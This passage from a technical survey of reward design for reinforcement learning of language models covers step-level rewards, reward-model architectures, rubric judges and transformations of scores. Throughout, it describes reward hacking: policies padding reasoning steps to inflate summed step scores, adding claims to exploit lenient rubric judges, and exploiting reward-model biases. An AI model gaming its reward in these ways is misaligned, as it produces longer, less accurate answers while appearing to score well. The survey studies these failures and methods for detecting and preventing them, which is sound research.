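However, the all-or-nothing reward was unreliable on the verb and alphabet pair. The model learned both instructions in about half of the runs and neither in the rest, depending on whether it happened to produce enough fully correct answers early. Half credit was more reliable but gave a worse result.

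The rule about starting probabilities also had exceptions, as some pairs with very unequal starting rates still worked well with half credit. In one pair, the model had to use every standard punctuation mark and mention at least seven names from a list. In another, it had to start with a verb and count from 10 to 50 in multiples of 7. The all-or-nothing reward sometimes failed on such pairs, usually when the model almost never followed both instructions at the start of training.

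The team saw similar patterns with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and OLMo-2-1B-Instruct. But they tried several pairs for each model and reported those that showed representative behaviour, so the results show that half credit can cause a stall, but not how often it does. They also cite work by Sun and colleagues, who began training with partial credit and later switched to an all-or-nothing reward. When full success was extremely rare at first, this worked better than using the all-or-nothing reward throughout.

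### Scoring each step of the reasoning

Partial credit can also go to the steps of an answer. A process reward model scores each step of a solution, so training can give different credit to a sound opening and the mistake that follows it. Kim and Yun (2026), in *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean*, list three sources for such scores. People can label each step as correct or not. A program can complete the solution many times from a given step and record how often the final answer is right, so six correct answers in eight completions give a score of 0.75. The scores can also be implicit, in which case nobody labels the steps.

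Standard reinforcement learning adds up the rewards that follow an action, so when the rewards are step scores, the total depends on the number of steps as well as their quality. Suppose a process reward model scores steps between 0 and 1. A correct solution with four steps at 0.9 each totals 3.6. A solution with ten obvious remarks at 0.95 each and one fatal error at 0.05 totals 9.55. The policy can raise its reward by restating the problem or splitting one step into several. If all the scores are zero or negative, the policy instead does best by writing as few steps as possible.

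Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, identify this sum as the main cause of reward hacking with process reward models. Their method, PURE, values a solution by its lowest future step score instead. The short solution above is then worth 0.9 and the padded one 0.05. To fit this into ordinary training software, they multiply each score $r_i$ by a weight that concentrates on the lowest scores:

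$$r_i^*=\frac{e^{-r_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{-r_j/T}}\;r_i$$

When the temperature $T$ is small, nearly all the weight falls on the worst step, so the sum of the new scores is close to the minimum.

In their experiments, training on the plain sum collapsed almost immediately. Training on the minimum reached about the same accuracy as training on checked final answers, in roughly 30% as many training steps. Also checking the final answers on a tenth of the problems further reduced hacking and produced the best model.

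The minimum removes the reward for padding, since an extra step cannot raise it. But a very short answer that makes no progress on the problem may still have a high minimum, because it contains nothing to criticise. This is one reason to keep some reward for the final answer.

### Rewarding progress or dividing up the final score

*Rewarding Progress* (Setlur et al., 2024) scores a step by how much it changes the chance of eventually reaching a correct answer. Suppose that chance is 30% at the start, 70% after the first step, still 70% after a remark that adds nothing, 90% after the next step, and 100% once the final step completes a correct solution. The steps earn 0.4, 0, 0.2 and 0.1. The total of 0.7 is the final outcome (1) minus the starting chance (0.3).

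As in potential shaping, the intermediate values cancel even if the estimates are wrong, provided the last value is the true outcome. If the learner credits each step with its own reward and all later ones, the estimates only reduce noise. Scoring each step only by its own change in estimated value gives more direct guidance, but errors in the estimates can then affect what the policy learns.

Setlur and colleagues estimate this chance by having a separate policy, which they call a prover, complete the solutions. If the prover always succeeds or always fails, whatever the starting point, a good step doesn't change the estimate. The prover must therefore be able to exploit good steps but not to recover from every bad one, and a weaker model can sometimes guide a stronger one. They report that reinforcement learning with these scores was five to six times as sample-efficient as training with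 a model that judged only outcomes, and more than 6% more accurate.

Another approach divides the final score among the parts of the answer. *Towards better dense rewards in Reinforcement Learning Applications* (Zhang, 2025) proposes using the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for sharing the proceeds of joint work. Each part receives its average contribution to the score across every order in which the parts could be added. Suppose an answer scores 0 with neither part A nor part B, 0.2 with only A, 0.4 with only B and 1 with both. A contributes 0.2 if added first and 0.6 if added second, so it receives 0.4. B contributes 0.4 if added first and 0.8 if added second, so it receives 0.6.

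The shares always add up to the full score minus the score of an empty answer, so splitting a sentence in two does not create extra reward. Computing the shares exactly requires scoring every combination of parts. An answer with 20 parts has over a million combinations, so long answers need larger parts or an approximation. Zhang also points out that a reward model trained on complete answers can be inaccurate on fragments. Shapley values depend on scoring answers with parts removed, so the way the method handles missing text affects the shares.

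If the final score is wrong, dividing it fairly among the words carries the error into their rewards. A policy that has found an exploit would then learn faster which words produce it.

### Steps checked by a proof assistant

Mathematical proofs written in a formal language avoid much of the guesswork. Lean is a program that checks such proofs. A proof consists of commands called tactics, and Lean reports which of them cause errors. Kim and Yun turned these reports into step rewards:

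- If the whole proof is valid, every tactic scores 1.
- If the proof fails, each tactic before the first error scores −0.05.
- The first faulty tactic and everything after it score −0.1, because the later steps build on an invalid one.

They subtract the share of successful proofs in the group from each score. They add the result to GRPO's usual advantage, but only on the first token of each tactic, which normally names the method the tactic uses.

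Suppose two of eight proofs succeed. GRPO gives every token of a failed proof an advantage of −0.58. A sound tactic in that proof gets a further −0.30 on its first token and a faulty one gets −0.35, so training discourages both, the sound one only slightly less. If all eight proofs fail, GRPO's own advantage is zero, but sound tactics still get −0.05 and faulty ones −0.1, so the group still provides a training signal. Adding sound but useless tactics to a failed proof therefore earns no positive advantage.

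The table shows the share of theorems proved within 64 attempts on the MiniF2F and ProofNet benchmarks. Both starting models have 7 billion parameters and had already been trained on STP, a large set of proofs.

| Starting model and benchmark | Before | Outcome only | Tactics only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STP-Lean, MiniF2F | 56.7% | 57.9% | 56.8% | 59.2% |
| STP-Lean, ProofNet | 19.1% | 19.0% | 17.9% | 19.0% |
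| DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5, MiniF2F | 57.2% | 57.4% | 57.8% | 57.8% |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5, ProofNet | 17.7% | 17.6% | 17.6% | 18.5% |

Combining step rewards with outcome rewards was never worse than training on outcomes alone, but most gains were around one percentage point or less, and STP-Lean did not improve on ProofNet. Details of the scoring mattered about as much as the step rewards. For STP-Lean on MiniF2F, spreading the tactic's advantage over all its tokens gave 57.8%, and dropping the rule about later tactics gave 58.2%.

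Lean reliably checks whether a tactic is valid, but not whether it brings the proof closer to completion. That may be why tactic scores alone helped little. Kim and Yun did not compare against learned process reward models, for which they lacked suitable training data. They also found the fixed penalties somewhat sensitive to the choice of model and dataset.

### Whether step labels make learning easier in principle

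Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) prove in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* that labelling every step of a solution has a smaller advantage over labelling only the whole solution than one might expect. If the data cover the situations that a good policy would meet, learning from outcome labels needs at most polynomially more data, in the number of steps, than learning from step labels, even though the number of possible solutions grows exponentially with their length.

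They also prove that the advantage function of any policy can serve as an optimal process reward, given a way to check final answers or to complete partial solutions. This supports scoring steps by progress and means that outcome checks can supply step scores without human labels.

The theorem is about how much data is needed, not how fast policy gradient learns, and a polynomial factor can still mean much more data when a solution has hundreds of steps. The theorem also assumes coverage, which is missing on the hardest tasks. If no sampled solution comes near a correct one, every outcome label is zero, and a label on an early step may be the only information available.

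## How the architecture of a reward model changes the scores it gives

Lean can check a proof step exactly, but most answers can't be checked this way, so a trained reward model has to score them. Developers can build that model in several ways from the same language model and human comparisons. Two designs that agree on familiar answers may disagree on new ones, and a policy keeps producing new answers during training.

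### Three ways to compute a score

An explicit reward model is the standard design described earlier, a language model with a linear head. The head works on the hidden state $h(x,y)$, a list of numbers that the language model computes from the prompt $x$ and answer $y$. With learned weights $u$, the score is

$$r(x,y)=u\cdot h(x,y)$$

An implicit reward model has no head. Its score compares the probability that the trained language model $\pi$ gives the answer with the probability under a reference model, usually the same model before training:

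$$r(x,y)=\beta\ln\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) scores an answer by a constant $\beta$ times the natural log of the ratio between its probability after training and its probability before. An answer whose probability has doubled therefore scores $0.69\beta$. DPO fits this score to human comparisons with the Bradley-Terry loss, so every model trained with DPO is also a reward model, although developers mostly use it directly as the policy.

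A generative reward model receives the prompt and the answer as text, along with a question such as "Is this answer correct?" In the simplest version, the score is the probability that the next word is "Yes". *Reward Auditor* (2025) describes a version that receives two answers, writes an explanation and names the better one. The reward is the log-probability of that verdict. Other versions write out a number or check the answer against a list of criteria, called a rubric.

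### Why implicit models depend on particular words

Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, trained explicit and implicit models from the same language models, with the same data and loss. To explain why the two generalise differently, they worked out how one training comparison changes the score of a new answer $\bar y$. They assumed that the hidden states stay fixed and only the last layer learns. For an explicit model, the change is

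$$\Delta r(\bar y)=\eta\,g\;h(\bar y)\cdot\big[h(y_c)-h(y_r)\big]$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $g$ is a positive number that shrinks as the model learns the pair. The score rises if the new answer's hidden state is closer to that of the chosen answer than to that of the rejected one. The exact words matter only through the hidden state, which tends to reflect meaning.

For an implicit model, the change is a sum over pairs of tokens, one from the new answer and one from a training answer. Each pair contributes the similarity of the hidden states just before the two tokens, multiplied by a coefficient:

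$$\rho=\mathbb{1}[\text{same token}]-p-q+o$$

Here $p$ is the probability of the new token in the training token's place, $q$ is the probability of the training token in the new token's place, and $o$ measures how much the two next-token distributions overlap. Pairs count positively if they involve the chosen answer and negatively if they involve the rejected one. The coefficient is positive when the tokens match, and often negative when they differ but each would fit in the other's place, as synonyms do.

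Suppose a training comparison prefers the one-word answer "yes" to "no", and the model starts with probabilities of 0.4 for "yes", 0.3 for "sure", 0.2 for "no" and 0.1 for "never". The overlap is the sum of the squared probabilities, 0.3. The coefficient for "sure" and "yes" is $0-0.3-0.4+0.3=-0.4$, and for "sure" and "no" it is −0.2, so the score of "sure" changes by −0.2. For the explicit model, suppose the hidden state is a single number measuring agreement: 1 for "yes", 0.9 for "sure", −0.9 for "never" and −1 for "no". Leaving out common factors, the changes are:

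| Answer | Explicit score | Implicit score |
|---|---|---|
| yes (chosen) | +2 | +0.8 |
| sure | +1.8 | −0.2 |
| never | −1.8 | −0.2 |
| no (rejected) | −2 | −1.2 |

The implicit model learns to score "yes" above "no", but it lowers the scores of "sure" and "never" equally, so it learns nothing about which is better. Razin and colleagues prove that when the hidden states are fixed and the training answers are single tokens, an implicit model's accuracy on pairs of unseen tokens stays at exactly 50%, however long training lasts. An explicit model can do much better if its hidden states for answers with similar meanings are close together.

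### Paraphrases, translations and new subjects

In a first test, training updated all the parameters. Each prompt asked whether the model agreed with a statement, and the reward models were trained to score four handwritten ways of agreeing above four ways of disagreeing. Both the explicit and the implicit models ranked these answers perfectly. On paraphrases, the explicit models still ranked every pair correctly, but the implicit models did so only about 2% of the time.

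That is far below the 50% in the theorem, which covers only one-token answers. Shared words may explain the difference. Two of the four rejected answers began with "My", as did both paraphrased agreements, so the implicit models may have learned in training to penalise that opening.

Razin and colleagues then trained reward models on 2,000 comparisons from UltraFeedback, using six language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. They used GPT-4.1 to paraphrase or translate the test answers, and also tested on mathematics and code. The table gives average ranking accuracy, and its generative model is the version that uses the probability of "Yes" as the score.

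| Test set | Explicit | Generative | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | 75.2% | 71.4% | 64.6% |
| UltraFeedback, paraphrased | 68.7% | 66.7% | 57.9% |
| UltraFeedback, in French | 64.5% | 66.0% | 61.6% |
| UltraFeedback, in Spanish | 66.2% | 67.2% | 61.2% |
| RewardBench mathematics | 51.3% | 49.7% | 73.7% |
| RewardMATH | 59.4% | 56.5% | 59.3% |
| RewardBench code | 75.4% | 78.6% | 83.0% |

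The implicit models were worst on chat answers, whether or not the answers had been reworded. Ordinary test answers also use different words from the training answers, so they are more like paraphrases than like answers on a new subject. But the implicit models were clearly best on two of the three sets from other subjects.

After training on RewardMATH instead, the explicit models reached 98.8% on the RewardBench mathematics problems and the implicit models 51.5%. The implicit models had done much better on those problems after training on general chat. Dependence on particular words can explain failures on reworded answers, but not why implicit models sometimes do better on a new subject, which Razin and colleagues leave as an open question.

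### Whether implicit models fail because they must also write

Another explanation for the weakness of implicit models is that their task is harder. Raising the score of a correct answer also raises the probability of writing it, so the model would have to learn to solve problems as well as judge solutions.

Razin and colleagues prove that a model can score every correct answer above every incorrect one and still be very unlikely to write a correct answer. Suppose training multiplies the probability of every correct answer by $e^{\delta/\beta}$ and then rescales all the probabilities to add up to 1. Every correct answer now scores exactly $\delta$ more than every incorrect one. If $\delta=\beta$, the chance of writing a correct answer has grown by a factor of at most $e \approx 2.7$, so a model that started with a one-in-a-billion chance still has less than a three-in-a-billion chance.

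They tested this on Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. Checking a proposed route is easy, but finding one is believed to be hard in large networks. They trained Pythia-1B on 1,000 networks of 10 points, each with one valid and one invalid route. On new networks, the implicit models ranked 99.3% of pairs correctly and the explicit models 98.0%. When they sampled one route per network from the implicit models, none was valid.

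With Llama-3.1-8B, two smaller differences between the designs did not explain the gap. It remained when the explicit model used the average hidden state of all the answer's tokens instead of only the last token's, and when the implicit model had no reference model.

### The margin between scores

Explicit models also separated answers more widely. Razin and colleagues measured the average gap between the scores of chosen and rejected answers, divided by the standard deviation of all scores on the test set. On UltraFeedback, this ratio was 1.01 for explicit models and 0.81 for implicit ones. If every gap were wider in that proportion, the reward variance for each prompt would be about 56% higher, which should make the objective less flat for policy gradient.

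This benefit is inferred, because the gaps were measured on answer pairs from datasets, not on a policy's own samples. Methods that rescale the scores for each prompt, such as GRPO, would also remove much of the difference. A wide gap can also favour the wrong answer. On RewardBench mathematics, the explicit models trained on chat had a margin of 1.09, higher than on UltraFeedback, but ranked only 51% of pairs correctly.

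### Equal test accuracy can hide disagreement

Reward models can score a policy's answers differently even if they have the same design and training data. In *Helping or Herding?* (2023), Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues pretrained five copies of the T5 language model at each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters. Copies of the same size differed only in the random seed, which set the initial weights and the sample of pretraining text. They then turned each copy into a reward model five times, using different seeds, which gave 25 reward models per task and size.

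On test data like the training data, the 25 models were almost equally accurate, with a standard deviation of at most 1.2 percentage points. The team then used one model to choose the best of several sampled answers and scored its choice with the others. Models from other pretraining seeds gave the chosen answers much lower scores than the model that chose them did. Models from the same pretraining seed gave them higher scores than those from other seeds, because they shared more of the choosing model's errors.

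When two reward models from different pretraining seeds each picked the best of 16 answers, they disagreed more than half the time on both summarisation and dialogue. Random picks would disagree 94% of the time. Larger models did not eliminate the disagreement, and reinforcement learning increased it, especially with a weak KL penalty. This problem is called underspecification because the training comparisons do not contain enough information to determine the scores of the answers that the policy will produce.

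Combining several reward models helps if their errors differ. But comparisons only determine a model's scores for each prompt up to an added constant. If one model happens to add 10 to every score for a prompt, that model's scores have no effect under a rule that takes the lowest score. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore added a small penalty on the square of the sum of the two compared responses' scores, which keeps each model's scores centred near zero.

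Groups of five reward models with different pretraining seeds worked better than groups that shared a pretraining seed, and both worked better than single models. But no group can correct an error that all its members share. Policies trained for summary quality still became too wordy, and those trained for factual accuracy still wrote summaries that were too short.

### Protecting the hidden state

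An explicit model generalises through its hidden states, so damage to them should harm its scores on new answers. Yang, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs*, point out that a new head starts with random weights, and that the early updates can distort what the language model learned in pretraining. Their method, GRM, keeps the original word-predicting head next to the reward head and trains both on the same hidden states:

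$$\mathcal{L}=(1-\alpha)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{reward}}+\alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{text}},\qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{text}}=-\log\sigma\big(\beta\log\pi(y_c\mid x)\big)$$

The first term is the usual Bradley-Terry loss. The second rewards the model for still being able to write the chosen answer, so the hidden states have to remain useful for generating text. The weight $\alpha$ sets the balance between the two terms.

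The table shows the accuracy of reward models built from the 2-billion-parameter Gemma model. The first test set resembles the training data and the other two do not.

| Training comparisons | Method | Unified-Feedback | HHH-Alignment | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400,000 | Standard | 72.1% | 73.4% | 71.2% |
| 400,000 | GRM | 73.2% | 79.8% | 73.4% |
| 40,000 | Standard | 68.8% | 70.3% | 69.1% |
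| 40,000 | GRM | 71.5% | 78.7% | 73.0% |

The gains were larger on unfamiliar data, as the explanation predicts. Freezing the language model and training only a new head gave just 63.8% accuracy on Unified-Feedback, so the hidden states need to adapt to the task. In reinforcement learning experiments where a larger model stood in for the true reward, its scores soon fell when the policy was trained on the standard reward model but kept rising when it was trained on GRM.

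### Narrowing the hidden state

Where GRM preserves information in the hidden state, *InfoRM* (2024), by Miao, Zhang and colleagues, tries to remove what does not help predict preferences. The network converts each answer into the mean and variance of a normal distribution, draws a short code $s$ from it, and computes the score $f(s)$ from that code alone. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L}=-\log\sigma\big(f(s_c)-f(s_r)\big)+\tau\big[\mathrm{KL}(p_c\,\|\,\mathcal{N}(0,I))+\mathrm{KL}(p_r\,\|\,\mathcal{N}(0,I))\big]$$

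where $p_c$ and $p_r$ are the distributions for the chosen and rejected answers, $\mathcal{N}(0,I)$ is a standard normal distribution and $\tau$ sets the price of information. If one number in the code has variance 1 and a mean of +1 for long answers and −1 for short ones, it adds 0.5 to the bracket for each answer. The model keeps that number only if knowing the length improves its predictions enough to cover the cost.

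The penalty removes information that is useless for predicting the labels, but some of the information that helps predict them may have little to do with quality. For example, if the people who made the comparisons tended to prefer longer answers, length helps predict their choices, so the bottleneck may keep it.

In simulations with a known true reward, the policy's true reward kept rising with InfoRM but eventually fell with a standard model. The same happened when a quarter of the labels were wrong. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025), by Miao, Ding and colleagues, extended the tests to newer models, with GPT-4 as the judge. For Qwen2.5-7B on prompts about harmful requests, the policy trained with InfoRM won 69.7% of comparisons against one trained with a standard reward model and lost 5.9%. When the standard run had a KL penalty, InfoRM won 29.7% and lost 37.8%,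 but on prompts about helpfulness it won 62.1% against the standard run with the penalty.

The codes may also help detect reward hacking. The codes of answers that GPT-4 labelled as hacked lay far from those of the starting model's answers. The 2025 paper therefore penalises this distance during reinforcement learning, which brought further, mostly modest gains.

### From written verdicts to usable scores

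Generative models can reason about an answer before judging it, which often makes them better at ranking. However, policy gradient needs scores with meaningful gaps between them. *RRC* (2026) compared an explicit and a generative model built from the same 3-billion-parameter Llama model and the same comparisons. The generative model ranked answers much better, but using its scores for reinforcement learning brought only marginal improvements. One reason is that after the model writes out its reasoning, it often puts nearly all the probability on one verdict. If it gives "Yes" a probability of nearly 1 for every good answer, that probability can't be used to distinguish good answers from excellent ones.

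*Think, then Score* (2026), which studies reward models for video, notes that when a model writes its score as a number, the usual training loss treats each possible number as a separate word. If the right score is 5, the loss penalises writing 4 about as much as writing 1. The Bradley-Terry loss instead acts on the score itself, raising the chosen answer's score and lowering the rejected one's.

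Whole-number scores also produce many ties. *Expected Value Alignment for Generative Reward Modeling in Formal Mathematics Verification* (2026) proposes averaging the possible scores, weighted by the probability the model gives each one. If the model gives 3 a probability of 0.2, 4 a probability of 0.75 and 5 a probability of 0.05, the score is 3.85 instead of 4. Answers that would all have scored 4 can then get different scores, so the group can still produce a gradient.

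Finer scores do not always train better policies. *CoRPO* (2025) compared a reward scale of −2, −1, 1 and 2 with one of whole numbers from 0 to 10. On familiar tasks, the average score over 16 attempts was 0.56 with the coarser scale and 0.37 with the finer one. The score for the best of 16 attempts was slightly lower with the coarser scale, at 0.83 compared with 0.85. *CoRPO* suggests that the coarser scale avoids rewarding trivial partial successes. But that scale also has no middle value and a wide gap between −1 and 1, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the number of levels.

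*Discretizing Reward Models* (Viswanathan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) explains how fine-grained scores can do harm. When asked to score answers to a prompt for the name of a winner at Wimbledon in 2019, one widely used explicit reward model gave −1.3 to Novak Djokovic, who won the men's singles, and −19.3 to Robert Farah, who won the men's doubles. It gave Jack Sock, who won nothing there that year, −18.8, which is higher than Farah's score.

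A reward model that never ranks a worse answer above a better one can still give different scores to equally good answers. Suppose true quality comes in equally spaced levels, and the model adds an error of up to half a level in either direction, with all errors in that range equally likely. These errors are too small to reverse the order of two unequal answers. But treating scores less than half a level apart as equal still leaves 25% of equally good pairs with different scores, and it hides 12.5% of the real differences between neighbouring levels.

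These errors depend on features of the answer, such as its style, so a policy can learn to exploit them. Viswanathan and colleagues therefore argue that reward variance helps only when it comes from real differences in quality. They propose grouping similar scores together, which the next section covers along with other transformations.

Generative scores can still work well in training. *CE-RM* (2026) used a 4-billion-parameter generative model to train Qwen3-8B with GRPO for 250 steps. When the reward model used extra computation for each score, the trained policy did better than the larger Qwen3-14B on Arena Hard, a benchmark in which language models judge responses to difficult user requests.

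### Rubrics and the errors of the judge

A rubric divides a judgement into separate criteria. Each criterion has a weight, a language model judge decides whether the answer meets it, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria met. Suppose a medical rubric gives 5 points for naming the right drug, 3 for the dose and 2 for a warning about side effects. An answer with the drug and the warning but not the dose earns 7 of the 10 points, so its reward is 0.7. Some systems instead give the judge the whole rubric and have it return a single score, as in *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* (2026).

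Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and scientific questions. One judge supplied the reward, and a panel of three stronger models from different companies checked its decisions. They measured how many of the policy's newly satisfied criteria all three panel members rejected.

With GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, that share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the stronger GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 28% and did not rise. The weak judge made about seven times as many such errors, but both judges made the same kinds in similar proportions:

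- In 36% of cases, the judge accepted an answer that met only part of a criterion, such as giving a dose without the required warning.
- In 35%, it gave credit for something the answer only implied.
- In 29%, it accepted a related idea or a mention of the general topic in place of the specific claim.

The rubric's own flaws remained when the judge was stronger. In the medical run with the strong judge, the panel preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubric, but preferred the original model on 78.4% when it judged overall quality without the rubric. On a seven-point scale, completeness rose by 1.07, while factual correctness fell by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91.

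The weighting of the rubrics is a likely reason. About 90% of the weight rewarded including something, and less than 9% penalised errors or unwanted content. A policy could therefore score higher by adding claims, and answers became longer and contained more false statements. Mahmoud and colleagues note that this evidence is correlational. They also ran each setup only once, and the panel may miss some of the same problems as the training judges.

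They found a warning sign that can be measured without an outside judge. They sampled answers from the policy with the rubric in its prompt, then measured how likely the policy was to write the same answers without the rubric. With the weak judge, this likelihood peaked within 100 training steps of the peak in the panel's score, while the training reward kept rising almost to the end.

Other work looks for reward hacking by comparing two judges' scores. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) models a judge's score as the true reward plus bias plus noise, where the bias may favour wordiness, flattery or self-praise. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) compares the training judge with a stronger one every 20 steps. If the training judge is too generous by a constant amount, that does not widen the gap between their scores, so a widening gap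 suggests that the policy is learning to exploit the training judge.

Rubric Dropout omits a random selection of criteria at each training step so that the rubric is harder to exploit. *RubricArmor* (2026) points out that this leaves the rubric's defects in place, and repairs them before reinforcement learning begins.

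## Rescaling, squashing and thresholding reward scores

A developer who cannot repair a reward model can still change its scores before using them in training. The simplest changes are monotone, meaning a higher-scoring answer never ends up below a lower-scoring one. If the change is also strictly increasing, every answer keeps its rank, so ranking accuracy stays the same and best-of-N sampling returns the same answer. Policy gradient can still produce a different policy, as in the earlier square-root example.

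Suppose a reward model scores answers relative to a reference answer, which scores 0. A poor answer scores −2, a good answer scores 1 and an answer full of impressive jargon scores 6. A steady policy always gives the good answer, while a gambling policy gives the poor answer half the time and the jargon-filled answer the other half.

| Change to the scores | Poor | Good | Jargon | Steady policy's average | Gambling policy's average |
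|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −2 | 1 | 6 | 1 | 2 |
| Doubling | −4 | 2 | 12 | 2 | 4 |
| Clipping at 2 | −2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Log-sigmoid | −2.13 | −0.31 | −0.002 | −0.31 | −1.06 |
| Sigmoid | 0.12 | 0.73 | 0.998 | 0.73 | 0.56 |
| Threshold at 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |

Doubling keeps the gambling policy ahead, while the last four changes all put the steady policy first. That reversal is a mistake if the jargon really deserves a 6, but an improvement if the 6 is an error of the reward model. A reversal requires at least three different scores, because any change to a pass-or-fail reward that still scores a pass above a fail is a linear rescaling.

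The slope of the transformation determines which improvements training favours. For a smooth function $f$ and scores between $a$ and $b$,

$$\mathbb{E}[f(r)]=f(a)+\int_a^b f'(t)\,P(r>t)\,dt$$

so the slope at $t$ is the weight on the policy's chance of scoring above $t$. *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves a similar result for an objective that averages the logarithms of these chances.

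### Linear rescaling and the KL penalty

A linear change has the same slope everywhere, so it cannot favour one range of scores over another. Its main effect, as noted earlier, is to change the relative strength of the KL penalty. With a penalty of strength $\lambda$, the best attainable policy for a prompt is

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\propto\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\lambda}$$

If two answers start out equally likely and their scores differ by 1, the best policy with $\lambda=1$ gives the higher-scoring answer 2.7 times as often as the other. Doubling the scores raises that ratio to 7.4. Adding the same constant to both scores leaves the ratio unchanged, even if the constant differs from prompt to prompt.

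In *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested two linear rescalings that adapt during training. Meanstd subtracts the running mean of the scores and divides by their running standard deviation. Minmax subtracts the running minimum and divides by the running range, which puts the scores between 0 and 1. When the policy reaches higher scores, the range widens and the same gap between two raw scores becomes smaller after rescaling, so the KL penalty becomes relatively stronger. A single outlier can have the same effect. If the scores so far range from −2 to 6, a gap of 3 becomes 0.375, but after one score of 30 it becomes 0.094.

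### Clipping

Clipping replaces the score $r$ with $\min(r,c)$. The slope is 1 below the ceiling $c$ and 0 above it, so all answers that score above $c$ get the same reward. If every sampled answer scores above $c$, the reward gives no gradient.

Fu and colleagues trained Gemma2-2B, a small Google model, with PPO. A fixed ceiling on the reward reduced reward hacking, as did raising the KL coefficient from 0.01 to 0.1. Clipping each score to within one standard deviation of the running mean failed completely, probably because the mean rises with the policy's scores, so the ceiling rises too and never stops them from increasing.

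### The log-sigmoid of the score relative to a reference answer

Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, derived a transformation from a definition of what training should achieve. Their argument has three steps:

1. Call an answer good if a person would prefer it to a chosen reference answer. The ideal policy multiplies each answer's starting probability by its chance of being good, raised to the power $1/\lambda$.
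2. The KL-penalised optimum multiplies the starting probability by $e^{u/\lambda}$, where $u$ is the reward used in training. The two match if $u$ is the logarithm of the chance of being good.
3. Under the Bradley-Terry model that chance is $\sigma(r-r_{\mathrm{ref}})$, so the reward should be

$$u(x,y)=\log\sigma\big(r(x,y)-r_{\mathrm{ref}}(x)\big)$$

The slope is 0.95 for an answer three points below the reference, 0.5 at the reference and 0.05 three points above it. Training therefore concentrates on prompts where the policy still does badly.

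Suppose one answer beats the reference 99% of the time and another 99.9%. Their raw scores differ by 2.3, so with $\lambda=1$ training on raw scores would multiply the odds of the second answer over the first by 10. Training on the log-sigmoid of the scores would multiply them by only 1.01. People would barely notice the difference between these answers, and the reward model probably cannot measure it reliably.

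The policy in the experiments was PaLM-2-XXS, a small Google model, and the reward models had 220 million parameters. For helpfulness, the reference score was the estimated 85th percentile of the starting model's scores on each prompt. For harmlessness, it was the score of a stock refusal. Policies trained on the transformed scores won more often than those trained on raw scores at every KL distance tested, according to both a larger reward model trained on the same preference data and a separate language model. They also relied less on formatting answers as lists and telling people to consult a professional, both of which the reward models overrated.

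The reference is essential. Using the log-sigmoid with a reference of zero for every prompt did worse than using raw scores, because the zero point of a Bradley-Terry score is arbitrary. Subtracting the reference without applying the log-sigmoid changed nothing, as the formula for the optimum predicts.

The log-sigmoid also changes how rewards combine. If judgements of helpfulness and harmlessness are independent for a given answer, the sum of the two transformed scores is the logarithm of the chance that the answer is good on both. Suppose one answer has a 90% chance on each and another has 45% and 99%. Their raw scores have the same sum, but the first answer is 1.8 times as likely to be good on both, so its transformed scores have a higher sum. Even best-of-N sampling can therefore choose a different answer when the transformed scores are added instead of the raw ones.

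### The sigmoid of the centred score

Fu and colleagues leave out the logarithm:

$$r_{\mathrm{RL}}=\frac1M\sum_{m=1}^{M}\sigma\big(r(x,y)-r(x,y^m_{\mathrm{ref}})\big)$$

Here $y^1_{\mathrm{ref}},\dots,y^M_{\mathrm{ref}}$ are answers sampled from the starting model. The result is the reward model's estimate of how often people would prefer the new answer to these references. With one reference, the slope is 0.25 where the scores tie and about 0.05 three points away in either direction. So the sigmoid, unlike the log-sigmoid, is also flat for very bad answers. This is rarely a problem at the start of training, because the policy begins as the starting model, so most of its scores lie near the references.

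Fu and colleagues trained Gemma2-2B on UltraFeedback prompts for one epoch with each method. The table gives win rates against the starting model on the AlpacaEval 2.0 benchmark, as judged by the language model DeepSeek-V3. The last column uses the checkpoint with the highest win rate on a separate test set.

| Transformation | After one epoch | Best checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1% | 70.5% |
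| Meanstd | 0.0% | 69.9% |
| Clipping around the running mean | 0.0% | 70.6% |
| Minmax | 67.0% | 69.0% |
| Log-sigmoid | 47.6% | 72.2% |
| Centred sigmoid | 70.8% | 69.4% |

The sigmoid kept a good policy from getting worse, though it did not raise peak performance. This is useful when frequent outside evaluation is impractical. The log-sigmoid reached the highest peak but then lost much of its gain, so the choice between the two depends partly on whether the developer can tell when to stop training.

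Minmax is linear but did nearly as well as the sigmoid, so squashing cannot explain the whole benefit. Some of it may come from smaller rewards, which make the KL penalty relatively stronger. In a second epoch, however, Minmax's performance declined while the sigmoid's did not.

Another part of the benefit comes from the critic, a network that PPO trains to predict returns. Large rewards make its predictions less accurate, which makes the policy's updates erratic. With A2C, which also uses a critic, Gemma2-2B collapsed to a win rate of 0.40 on raw scores but stayed near 0.74 with the sigmoid. The effect was smaller with GRPO, which has no critic. Llama3.1-8B fell from 0.68 to about 0.52 on raw scores and 0.62 with the sigmoid, while Qwen3-4B-Base did slightly better on raw scores (0.84) than with the sigmoid (0.81).

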